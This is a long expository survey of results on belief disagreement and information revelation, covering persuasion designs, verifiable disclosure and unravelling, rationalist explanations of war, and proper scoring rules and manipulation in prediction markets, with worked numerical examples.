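With a common prior again, a designer who wants two listeners to disagree can show them different evidence. Each listener knows how the designer produces the evidence but doesn't see what the other was shown. The designer can't always make one certain that an event will happen and the other certain that it won't, because each could then infer the other's posterior from its own, and the disagreement would be common knowledge.

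Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, turn this into a bound. Take any group of messages G₁ that the first listener might receive and any group G₂ that the second might receive, and let x₁ and x₂ be their posteriors. Then

P(first gets a G₁ message and second doesn't get a G₂ message) ≥ E[x₁; G₁] − E[x₂; G₂],

where E[x; G] is the average of x when messages outside G count as zero. This average equals the probability that the event happens and the message is in G. The inequality follows because the event can't occur with G₁ more often than with G₂ except in cases where G₁ occurs without G₂. If the two groups always occur together, the left side is zero, and applying the inequality in both directions gives Aumann's theorem.

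For example, suppose the prior is 1/2 and each listener ends at 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. Let G₁ be the messages that put the first listener at 0.9 and G₂ those that put the second at 0.1. The right side is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4, so both listeners are at 0.9 at least 40% of the time. By the same argument, both are at 0.1 at least 40% of the time, so they can contradict each other at most 20% of the time.

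This limit exists because the listeners contradict each other only when one of them leans the wrong way, and a rational listener at 0.9 or 0.1 does that just 10% of the time. The designer reaches the limit by never misleading both at once. This is possible because, once the designer has fixed how often each listener gets each message in a given state, it can coordinate the messages in that state however it likes (*Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, 2023). Weaker evidence allows more conflict, so listeners who end at 2/3 or 1/3 can be on opposite sides two-thirds of the time.

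Arieli and colleagues prove that the designer can maximize the expected squared gap between the listeners' posteriors by telling one listener everything and the other nothing. With a prior of 1/2, this expected squared gap is 0.25.

A designer who cares only about extreme disagreement faces a different limit. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, prove that two listeners' probabilities can differ by 0.8 or more at most a third of the time, whatever the prior. The limit is higher with more listeners, since any two of them can be the pair that disagrees. By the formula in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (2022), it is one half for three listeners, and with six the designer can bring the chance of such a disagreement arbitrarily close to 1.

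All these designs depend on keeping the listeners from sharing their probabilities. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the designer never misleads both listeners, so if they honestly exchanged their numbers and both held 0.9, they would know that the event will happen. If one held 0.9 and the other 0.1, both would move to 1/2. *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions* (Lang, 2023) reaches a similar result for contestants who each care about a different event, namely their own victory. If exactly one contestant will win, and it is common knowledge how likely each thinks their own victory is, those probabilities must add up to 1, so a designer who has privately convinced three contestants that they will probably win must keep them from talking to each other.

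## Does agreement return when claims can be proved?

In the four-state example, A reported 1/2 whether or not it was true, and B ignored the report. Now suppose that in states 1 and 2, but not in state 3, A holds a document proving that the state is 1 or 2. The document is verifiable evidence, which its holder can withhold but cannot fake.

A shows the document whenever it can, because B's probability then rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If A shows nothing, B concludes that the state is 3 and lowers its probability to 0. The two agree in every state, as they did when A was honest, although A still wants B's probability to be as high as possible. A doesn't have to commit in advance, unlike the prosecutor who chose a test before knowing its result.

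### Why silence unravels

Economists trace the general argument to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose a seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can show a free certificate that states it. The buyer pays an amount equal to their estimate of the quality, so the seller wants a high estimate whatever the true quality is.

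If no seller showed a certificate, the buyer would estimate 2.5. A seller of quality 4 could then do better by proving it. But once the buyer expects such sellers to come forward, a silent seller must have quality 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer's estimate after silence falls to 2. A seller of quality 3 then has a reason to come forward too, and the same reasoning applies next to a seller of quality 2.

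| Sellers who prove their quality | Buyer's estimate after silence | Best seller still silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 and 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4, 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

The process ends when only the worst seller is silent, and the buyer then knows every seller's quality. No other outcome is stable, because in any group of silent sellers with different qualities, the best seller's quality is above the group's average, and that seller would gain by proving it. Buyers in Milgrom's model therefore expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

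Unlike cheap talk, this game has no babbling equilibrium, because a rational buyer can't ignore a certificate. Each seller proves its quality only to avoid being taken for a worse one. Sellers as a group gain nothing from this, because the buyer's estimate averages 2.5 whether or not they disclose.

A buyer can infer the exact quality from a certificate that proves only a minimum. If a seller of quality 3 can prove only that the quality is "at least 3", a sceptical buyer assumes that a better seller would have proved more, and so estimates 3.

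The same scepticism works on the Crawford-Sobel speaker, who wants the listener's estimate to be slightly too high. If this speaker can prove that the state is at least some number, the listener assumes that it is exactly that number, and takes silence to mean that the state is 0. This removes the remaining disagreement, and the speaker gains as much as it would if it could commit to telling the truth. Both sides therefore benefit from proof, although their goals are unchanged.

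### When can scepticism work?

The buyer could respond to silence by assuming the worst because everyone knew what the worst was. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, study when this approach leads to full disclosure in games between players with diverging interests. They consider equilibria in which the other players attribute any unexpected message or silence to a speaker with one particular piece of private information.

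Such a response deters concealment only if the listener attributes the message to the right type. That type must be able to send the message, and no other type able to send it would rather be mistaken for that type than be known for what it is. For a silent seller, the right type is quality 1.

The evidence must also be rich enough for each type to distinguish itself from those that would like to imitate it. If an inspector's only certificate were a pass covering qualities 3 and 4, sellers of quality 4 could not separate themselves from sellers of quality 3, and the buyer would estimate 3.5 for both. Hagenbach and colleagues identify a class of games in which a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when the evidence has a richness property of this kind. Their applications include voters who deliberate before a vote and speakers whose information has several dimensions.

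A conflict of goals can still block disclosure if no type is clearly the worst one to be taken for. Suppose a fugitive is hiding in one of two towns, each equally likely, and could prove which one. Unlike the seller, who wanted the buyer to believe something specific, the fugitive only wants the police to be wrong. If the police respond to silence by searching one town, a fugitive in the other is glad to stay silent. The fugitive therefore reveals nothing, and the police still assign probability 1/2 to each town.

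Doubt about what the speaker wants has a similar effect. Suppose the Crawford-Sobel listener doesn't know whether the speaker wants the estimate to be too high or too low. If the listener responds to silence with an estimate above 0, a speaker who wants a high estimate stays silent when the state is just below that estimate. If the listener responds with an estimate of 0, a speaker who wants a low one stays silent when the state is just above 0. Full disclosure is impossible either way, although each kind of speaker would disclose everything to a listener who knew the speaker's bias.

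### Rival informants

A listener who isn't sceptical can still learn the truth if a second informant has the opposite interest. Suppose the seller has a competitor who also knows the product's quality, can also prove it and wants the buyer's estimate to be low. The buyer naively estimates 2.5 unless someone shows evidence. If the quality is 3 or 4, the seller proves it, and if it is 1 or 2, the competitor does. The buyer therefore always learns the quality without having to think about anyone's motives.

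Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made this argument in 1986. It holds if, for every mistake the listener might make, at least one informant would prefer the listener to know the truth and can prove it. Two sellers who both want a high estimate would leave the naive buyer's estimate at 2.5 whenever the quality was 1 or 2, so adding informants helps only if they want different things.

Access to evidence matters as much as opposed interests. A competitor may know that a car has been badly maintained but be unable to prove it, because only the owner holds the service record. A naive buyer then gains nothing from hearing the competitor. A sceptical buyer can still learn about the car, because she treats the owner's failure to show the record as evidence of bad maintenance.

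### Where unravelling stops

Proof often costs something. Suppose a certificate costs the seller 1.2, in the same units as the buyer's estimate. A seller of quality 4 still gains by proving it, since 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 is more than 2.5. The estimate after silence then falls to 2, but a seller of quality 3 would get only 1.8 after buying a certificate, so they stay silent. The unravelling stops after one step. Residual disagreement is 0.5, compared with 1.25 if nobody disclosed anything. There is a second equilibrium in which sellers of quality 3 also pay, because the buyer expects them to and estimates only 1.5 after silence. If the certificate costs less than 0.5, every seller above the lowest quality buys one.

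Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is costly, another source of information can make the listener worse off. They start from the result that, roughly, when two agents have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's posterior closer, on average, to its own prior. A good seller who expects other sources to correct the buyer's low estimate has less reason to pay for a certificate.

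The buyer can lose from extra information. Suppose a magazine publishes the product's true quality half the time, whatever that quality is, and the seller must decide whether to buy a certificate before knowing if the magazine will publish. If a seller of quality 4 stays silent, the buyer's estimate is 4 when the magazine publishes and at least 2 when it doesn't, as long as sellers of lower quality are silent too. The seller can expect at least 3 from silence, compared with 2.8 from a certificate, so no seller buys one. The buyer then learns the quality half the time and nothing otherwise, which raises residual disagreement from 0.5 to 0.625.

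The effect reverses when informants must pay to conceal or falsify information rather than to reveal it. Kartik and colleagues show that, under some conditions, each informant then reveals more when the others do, because it isn't worth paying to create a false impression that the others will probably correct.

Unravelling also stops if the speaker may have no evidence to show, a case that the accounting theorist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the seller has tested the product, and a seller who hasn't tested it doesn't know the quality and can't prove that there was no test. The buyer can no longer assume that a silent seller is hiding a bad result. In equilibrium, sellers who know that the quality is 3 or 4 prove it, and those who know that it is 1 or 2 say nothing. The buyer's estimate after silence is about 2.17, which is higher than the true quality whenever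 the seller is hiding a result.

The seller with no test result is worse off, because they estimate the quality at 2.5 but can't persuade the buyer that they have nothing to hide. If the chance of a test rises to 90%, only sellers with a result of 1 still hide it, but the buyer's estimate after silence drops to about 1.46. When evidence is more likely to exist, sellers can conceal less, but the buyer underrates a seller who has none by a larger amount.

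*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar seller, whose test is occasionally inconclusive, and finds that the speaker in such settings always withholds some information in equilibrium.

Finally, the listener may not be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, in both their actions and their stated beliefs.

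This suggests that the senders had correctly worked out that they benefit from hiding bad news when the listener doesn't assume the worst. The need for feedback is a serious limitation outside the laboratory, because a buyer may never find out what a silent seller knew.

Naive listeners can also leave sceptical ones less informed. Suppose three-quarters of buyers estimate 2.5 after silence, regardless of which sellers stay silent, and sellers can't tell the buyers apart. A seller of quality 2 then gets an average estimate of more than 2 by staying silent, so sellers of quality 1 and 2 both stay silent. Sceptical buyers understand this, but their best estimate after silence is 1.5, whereas they would have learned the exact quality if all buyers were sceptical.

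### Two countries that disagree about a war

Countries preparing for war have strong reasons to agree about the odds. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and won't accept a smaller share. B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and won't accept less than that, so no split satisfies both.

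If the two sides agreed on A's chance of winning, p, both would rather accept any split that gave A between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1 than fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that such a range always exists when war is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Disagreement about the odds removes the range only if the disagreement is larger than the two sides' combined costs, as it is here (0.3 against 0.2).

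Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree about the odds of winning a war only if they have different information, and cites Aumann's theorem in support. Each side should realise that the other may know something it doesn't. By pooling what they know, they would arrive at a common estimate and find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. A rationalist explanation of war therefore has to account for what stops them from pooling their information and settling.

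Fearon argues that each side wants a good deal as well as peace, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. In his model, before one country makes a demand, the other can announce which interests it would fight for. If it loses nothing by making the announcement, the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, except possibly in equilibria where the first country picks its demand at random. This is the same problem as in the four-state example, with a country in place of the seller.

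In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect. A few days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor had his own secret to protect and didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do if war came.

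Leaders can make such warnings credible by mobilising troops or by staking their reputation at home on a promise to fight. A country that is less willing to fight would hesitate to do the same. But these signals work because they create a real risk of war, so countries that use them to show they are willing to fight may end up fighting.

Proving one's strength directly, as the good seller does, would be safer. Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to explain why this can be impossible. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but Russia saw no need to. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had merely announced its strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win,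 the plan might no longer have worked.

Suppose B has a secret plan that reduces A's chance of winning a war to 0.4. If B proves that the plan exists, A prepares for it and A's chance rises to 0.65. A will then insist on at least 0.55 of the prize, which leaves B with at most 0.45. B can expect 0.5 if it keeps the plan secret and fights, so it prefers war to any deal it could get by proving its strength. This happens because the proof would raise A's chance of winning by more than the total cost of the war. Certifying a product, by contrast, does not change its quality.

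Even full agreement about the odds would not guarantee peace. Suppose both sides know that A would win half the time, but A doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.05 or 0.3 of the prize's value, which are equally likely. A can safely demand 0.55 of the prize. If A demands 0.8, B will accept if its costs are high and fight if they are low. War is worth 0.4 to A, so the larger demand gets A 0.6 on average, and A will choose it despite the 50% risk of war.

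### Can mutual optimism cause a war?

According to the mutual-optimism explanation, wars begin because both sides expect to do well. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that this can't explain wars between rational leaders, at least if either side could still stop the war.

Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they play for a stake of 1, which goes to the player with the higher number, and each pays a small fee to play. A player who rolls a 4 beats three of the other player's six possible numbers and loses to two, so playing looks worthwhile.

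But Bob will reason in the same way and refuse to play with a 3 or less. If he agrees, he has at least a 4, so Alice should refuse with a 4 because she can at best tie. Once both refuse with a 4, a 5 can at best tie too, so they should also refuse with a 5. That leaves only players with a 6, who would tie and still pay the fee, so nobody plays. The reasoning is the same as with the seller's certificate, except that here the players reveal information by being willing to play.

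Fey and Ramsay's theorem covers any game in which war is costly, breaks out only if both sides stand firm, and is public, so that both know when it is about to happen. Each side can instead choose a settlement, whose terms may depend on the true state of the world but not on who asked for it. If the two sides share a prior, they do not fight in any equilibrium.

The proof uses the same averaging as Aumann's. Let W be the set of states in which war breaks out. Because war is public, W consists of whole blocks of A's information partition and also of whole blocks of B's. In each of A's blocks in W, A must expect at least as much from war, after costs, as from the settlement, or it would settle. The same condition therefore holds for A's average over W, and likewise for B's. But the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1 in every state, and so do their shares of the settlement. Adding the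 two conditions therefore implies that 1 minus the total costs of war is at least 1, which is impossible.

This requires only that the decision to fight be common knowledge, whereas Aumann's theorem requires common knowledge of the two posteriors. Neither side has to be honest, because each learns from what the other does. A may hold a posterior of 0.7 and B one of 0.4 after reading their own intelligence reports, but they can't both keep these posteriors once each sees that the other would rather fight than settle.

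Fey and Ramsay prove that the result still holds when leaders are irrational in some ways, such as ignoring unwelcome information. It can fail if leaders wrongly rule out the true state of the world or start from different priors.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that the theorem depends on letting one side impose peace on the other. They describe two countries that would each win a war half the time. Fighting would take 1/4 from each, so war is worth 1/4 to each. The settlement gives one country 4/5 and the other 1/5. The second country would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because the first chooses to settle. Both countries are fully informed in this example, so their beliefs don't explain the peace.

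In the bargaining model that Slantchev and Tarar prefer, one side makes a single offer and the other accepts it or goes to war. To apply the earlier numbers to this model, suppose A holds very little of the prize now and will fight unless it gets more. A knows its chance of winning is 0.7, but B thinks the chance is 0.7 with probability 1/4 and 0.3 with probability 3/4, which averages to 0.4.

B could offer A 0.6, which A would accept whether strong or weak, and keep 0.4. Or it could offer 0.2, which only a weak A would accept. B would then keep 0.8 three times in four and get 0.2 from war the rest of the time, for an average of 0.65. That is more than 0.4, so B makes the low offer. A is in fact strong, so it rejects the offer and they fight.

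Once A rejects the offer, A and B no longer disagree. A weak A would have accepted, so B learns from the rejection that A's chance is 0.7. B would now be willing to offer 0.6, but the model doesn't allow a second offer. Fey and Ramsay had objected to models of this kind for that reason. In their view, such a war results from the rules of the bargaining, and two countries that could talk to each other would do so.

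Slantchev and Tarar answer that with three or more possible strengths, B can remain optimistic after a rejection and would make another low offer if it could. They also argue that if B could always prevent a war by reopening talks, it would never have to concede anything, and A would keep its small share forever, even if A was sure to do better by fighting. A threat of war therefore influences bargaining only if the other side can't cancel it at the last moment.

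Part of the dispute is about what optimism means. Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic if it thinks the probability that A is strong is low enough to make the low offer worthwhile, which here means below 2/3. Suppose B thinks this probability is 0.6. B then puts A's chance of winning at 0.54 and would rather let A have 0.6 than fight, and a strong A would accept 0.6. This split would satisfy both sides, but B still makes the low offer because it is worth 0.44 to B on average, while offering A 0.6 would leave B with 0.4. If war follows, it is because B gambled on a better deal, which isn't the same as both sides expecting more from war than from any possible settlement.

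In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay accept models in which either side can start a war. They argue that in many of these models, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. That weakens optimism as a general explanation of war, but it doesn't justify the assumption that either side can insist on peace, since a country can invade a neighbour that would rather settle.

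The logic of Aumann's theorem applies whenever both sides have to consent and can see what the other has chosen, so Slantchev and Tarar go too far in concluding that the theorem has no implications for the mutual-optimism explanation. But they are right that war rarely meets these conditions, and they contrast it with trade in a risky asset. Anyone can decline a trade and keep what they have, so offering to trade reveals confidence, and a trader with good private information can't hide it. In a crisis, a country that looks ready to fight may only be hoping for concessions, so a strong country can't easily show that it is strong.

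## Can bets and scoring rules make honest reports pay?

A speaker often can't prove what it knows, but the listener may be able to compare its forecast with what happens later. Someone could then pay the speaker for accuracy, though some natural payment formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7 and earns 1 minus the distance between its report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A report of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.7.

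A proper scoring rule is a payment that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports its true probability. The oldest example is the quadratic rule, which charges the forecaster the squared distance between the report and the outcome. If the forecaster believes p and reports r, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when r = p. In the rain example, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Both rules rely on the forecaster caring only about its average payment and gaining nothing else from the report.

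### Paying for a dialogue

Hanson's market scoring rule applies such a payment to a whole conversation. A sponsor posts a starting forecast, and traders take turns replacing it. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives, for each revision, the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. A trader therefore earns nothing for repeating the last forecast and loses money for making it worse.

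Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, points out that if each trader considers only the current payment, this game is the dialogue of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. Each trader announces its posterior because that maximises its expected score.

Suppose the four-state example starts with a forecast of 1/2 and uses the quadratic rule. A's first announcement repeats the forecast and earns nothing. B then moves it to 1/3. E happens in the true state, so B loses 7/36, and A earns 7/36 by moving the forecast back to 1/2. B was still right to make the move, because it earns 1/12 on average over the four states. A's revision earns 1/24 on average.

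These are the steps from 1/4 to 1/3 to 3/8 in Aaronson's proof. Under the quadratic rule, an agent who honestly revises the forecast earns, on average, the mean squared change in the forecast. This same quantity limits how long honest agents can disagree. The sponsor expects to pay the sum of these amounts, which is 1/8 here.

In practice, traders usually buy and sell shares that pay 1 if the event happens. An automated market maker raises the price as they buy, so a trader maximizing expected profit from a single purchase keeps buying until the price equals their posterior probability of the event. Companies including Ford and General Electric have used such prediction markets.

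### Waiting and bluffing

A trader who expects another turn has to consider how others will use its forecast. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and forecast the probability that both coins land heads. The forecast starts at 1/4. Alice moves first, Bob second and Alice last, under the quadratic rule.

If Alice reports honestly at once, she moves the forecast to 1/2 after heads and to 0 after tails. Bob then knows the answer and sets the final forecast to match it. On average, Alice earns 1/16 and Bob earns 1/8. If Alice leaves the forecast at 1/4 and waits, Bob has to move knowing only his own coin, and Alice sets the final forecast. She then earns 1/8 on average and Bob earns 1/16.

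Alice could do even better if Bob trusted her first move. If she has tails but moves the forecast to 1/2, as if she had heads, she loses 3/16 on that move. But half the time Bob has heads and raises the forecast to 1, and she earns 1 by correcting it to 0. Her average profit with tails is 5/16, compared with 1/16 from honesty. Bob can work this out, so prompt honesty isn't an equilibrium.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, call it bluffing when traders bet against their own information to mislead later traders and profit from their mistakes. They find that under the logarithmic rule, traders' behaviour depends on how their private signals are related. If the signals are independent of each other, like the two coins, truthful betting is not an equilibrium. If the signals are independent given the outcome, the only equilibrium is for every trader to reveal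 its information at the first opportunity.

Their example of the second case is a batch of products made from either good or poor materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are poor. Each buyer sees only whether their own product breaks.

The two coins are complements, meaning each is worth more when combined with the other. As *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains, a trader who bets second after an honest first bet effectively sees both signals, so a trader earns more by holding out. The buyers' observations are substitutes because each contains part of the information in the other, so a trader earns more by going first. For example, if two such signals are each right 70% of the time and the prior is 1/2, the first honest trader earns 0.040 under the quadratic rule and the second earns 0.029.

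Chen and colleagues prove the result for substitutes by examining Bob's expected profit, which increases with how unpredictable his signal still is to someone who has seen Alice's move. When the signals measure the same thing, Alice's honest forecast also helps to predict Bob's signal. Bob's expected profit is therefore lowest when Alice is honest, and whatever he doesn't earn goes to her.

The incentive to report honestly also depends on the scoring rule. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) studies forecasters whose signals follow a normal distribution. The logarithmic rule makes it optimal to report honestly without delay if the signals are weakly correlated, but the quadratic rule never does for a forecaster who reports more than once.

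One remedy is to pay less for later forecasts. Chen and colleagues shrink the payment for each improvement as time passes, which discourages bluffing but, as Ban notes, doesn't rule it out. Ban instead discounts each forecast's score according to its timing, and finds that this can restore prompt, honest reporting unless the signals are perfectly correlated. Another remedy is to pay everyone the score of the final forecast. The forecasters then all want the same thing, so they have no reason to mislead each other. But they also have no reason to hurry, and people who know nothing get paid as well.

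### When does the price reveal everything?

Traders' information can eventually reach the price even if they wait or bluff. Ostrovsky assumes that traders take turns infinitely often before a deadline, and proves that for a large class of securities (contracts whose payoffs depend on the state), the forecast converges to the one the traders would make if they pooled their information. This happens in every equilibrium, for any common prior and any strictly proper scoring rule, whether or not the traders plan ahead.

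The security has to be "separable". Roughly, this means that while its value is still uncertain, traders can't all have the same estimate of it in every state they consider possible. This must hold for every possible prior, including those that traders might reach during trading.

A security that pays 1 if both coins land heads is separable. Suppose Alice and Bob were stuck on the same estimate of its value. If either might have tails, that estimate would have to be 0, since whoever had tails would know the security is worthless. Both would then have to rule out two heads, so the security would certainly pay 0. If neither might have tails, it would certainly pay 1. So Alice may wait or bluff at first, but the price must eventually reveal what the security pays.

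A security that pays 1 if the coins differ is not separable, because both traders can settle on a forecast of 1/2 that neither can expect to profit by changing. Paying for accuracy therefore doesn't solve the problem of false consensus.

Ostrovsky's proof uses an onlooker who knows the traders' strategies and sees every forecast but has no private information. The onlooker's beliefs must converge, because they are probabilities that never change in a predictable direction. Suppose they converged while the security's value was still uncertain. Separability implies that some trader could then expect a profit from changing the forecast, and that this profit would not shrink to zero as the deadline approached. A trader who kept passing it up would not be maximising its payoff, so the onlooker can't remain uncertain in the limit in equilibrium.

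In Ostrovsky's market, unlike in cheap talk, any remaining ignorance about a separable security is an opportunity for someone to earn money.

This guarantee is less useful when the market's designer doesn't know who holds which information. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2025), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, show that a security can switch between separable and non-separable when the traders' information partitions change. Apart from constant payoffs, only two kinds of security are separable whatever the traders know. The first pays one amount in a single state and a different amount in all others. The second pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another and a middle amount in all others.

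Letting traders buy extra information can help. When everyone is stuck on the same estimate, a trader may pay for a noisy signal and move the price, which restarts the exchange of information. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that if information is cheap enough, a security that pays a different amount in each state always reveals the traders' pooled information. But no positive cost is low enough to guarantee this for the security that pays if the coins differ, because traders may already be so sure of the answer that a signal is worth less to them than it costs. The same is true of any yes-or-no question if at least two states lead to each answer, since the designer can't rule out an unlucky division of information among the traders.

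### A forecaster with an outside stake

So far, traders have misled each other only to earn more from later forecasts. A seller or a political campaign may also have an outside stake, which is a gain from what others believe, apart from any payment for accuracy. Suppose a forecaster pays a penalty of k times the squared error and gains s for each unit it adds to the reported probability. Leaving out what it can't influence, its expected payoff is

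sr − k(r − p)².

Raising the report slightly adds s per unit and costs 2k(r − p) per unit. The two are equal when

r = p + s/(2k).

A proper scoring rule alone makes honesty optimal, but it barely penalizes small lies. Misreporting a probability by 0.01 lowers the expected payment by only 0.0001k. Any other stake, however small, therefore leads to some exaggeration.

If the listener knows s and k, the exaggeration does little harm. With k = 1 and s = 0.2, a forecaster who believes 0.4 reports 0.5, and the listener subtracts 0.1. The two agree even though every report is false. Unlike a speaker in cheap talk, the forecaster keeps the exaggeration at 0.1, because it would lose more than it gained by exaggerating further.

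The code fails near the top of the scale because a probability can't exceed 1. With an exaggeration of 0.1, every forecaster whose belief is 0.9 or higher reports 1, and the listener can't tell them apart. If all beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the residual disagreement is only 0.00008. When s rises to 0.8, every forecaster whose belief is 0.6 or higher reports 1, and the residual disagreement is 0.005. Once s reaches 2k, every forecaster reports 1 and the listener learns nothing.

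Navin Kartik, who studied penalties for lying ("lying costs"), found the same crowding at the top when the scale of possible claims has an upper limit. A scoring rule is in effect a designed penalty for lying, except that it also penalises honest forecasters for bad luck.

A listener who doesn't know how much a forecaster exaggerates, s, can't always tell what the forecaster believes. Suppose the forecaster's belief is 0.3 or 0.5 and s is 0 or 0.2, with all four combinations equally likely. A report of 0.5 may come from an honest forecaster who believes 0.5 or from an exaggerating one who believes 0.3, so the listener estimates 0.4. The mean squared gap between the listener's estimate and the forecaster's belief is then 0.005, half of what it would be with no report. An honest forecaster who believes 0.5 has no way to show it.

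A larger k shrinks every exaggeration, but it can be expensive. To keep the exaggeration to 0.01, k has to be 50 times s. If a campaign would gain $1 million from moving the reported probability from 0 to 1, the penalty for a completely wrong forecast would have to be $50 million.

Scoring also fails if nobody ever sees the outcome. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives the example of a company that asks for forecasts of how well a new electric car would sell. If pessimistic forecasts persuade the company not to build the car, it can't score them, so an employee who wants the project cancelled could give a low forecast with little risk. The paper appears to be the first in its field to formalise the problem of forecasters who have an outside stake in the decision.

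### Can someone buy a false price?

A market has an advantage over a single forecaster because other traders can profit from correcting an exaggeration. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader who wants the price to be close to some target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and allow for it, so the average doesn't affect prices. Although uncertain motives make a lone forecaster less informative, greater uncertainty about this trader's target can make the price more accurate on average. This is because it creates mistakes that informed traders can profit from, which gives people a reason to become informed.

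Early experiments supported this optimism. In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter reported on a laboratory market in which some traders had an incentive to distort the price. These traders made biased offers, but the others compensated by adjusting the prices they would accept, and the market was no less accurate. But in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), Deck, Lin and Porter presented laboratory evidence that such markets are not robust to manipulation.

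The largest field experiment also found lasting effects. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where users bet with a currency they could convert into charitable donations. Each bet raised or lowered the price by 5 percentage points, and they left a third group of markets alone. The initial 10-point gap between the raised and lowered prices shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

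These bets contained no information, but other traders couldn't know that. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the effect lasts partly because traders learn from the price, so a false move changes some of their beliefs. Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders and on questions that also appeared on another forecasting site, where traders could find an independent estimate. A 5-point change may also have lasted because the new price still looked plausible, so the result doesn't show that someone could make a wildly wrong price last.

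In 2024, a French bettor on Polymarket put $45 million on Donald Trump to win the election, temporarily raising his odds in the market. Someone who saw only the price could not tell whether such a bettor was confident or wanted to create an impression of confidence.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market with 100 well-informed bettors and one rich bettor, or "whale", who overvalued the contract by 0.1 and never changed its mind. The whale needed about 40% of the market's money to cause a meaningful error. In a simplified version of the model without herding, the error in the price equals the whale's share of the money times its own error, so a whale with 40% of the money moves the price by 0.04.

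This result may not carry over to elections, because the ordinary bettors in the simulation keep receiving fresh, independent signals of the truth, which people betting on an election may not have. When Smart and colleagues let bettors copy the market price, strong copying slowed the recovery from a distortion and could make the price oscillate. Under the simple formula, a whale with a larger error also moves the price further, and a whale that wants to influence others can choose how wrong to appear.

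Manipulators can also do harm by making people distrust accurate prices. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan report an experiment in which managers could base decisions on a market's prices. The managers underused the prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

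### Why opponents refuse to bet

A and B might bet against each other without a sponsor. Suppose A can pay B 0.4 for a contract that pays A 1 if E happens. In the true state of the four-state example, A initially gives E a probability of 1/2 and B gives it 1/3, so both expect to profit.

But in state 4, B would be certain of E and would refuse to sell. So if B is willing to sell, A learns that the state isn't 4. In state 3, A would then know that E hadn't happened and would withdraw. If A still wants to buy, B learns that the state is 1 or 2, raises its probability of E to 1/2 and refuses to sell for 0.4.

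Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this no-trade theorem in 1982. Chen and colleagues explain that, as a result, rational, risk-neutral traders who share a prior don't trade at all in an unsubsidised prediction market, however different their information. The reason is the same averaging as in Fey and Ramsay's theorem about war, applied here to profits that add up to zero. A market scoring rule avoids this problem only because its sponsor expects to lose money.

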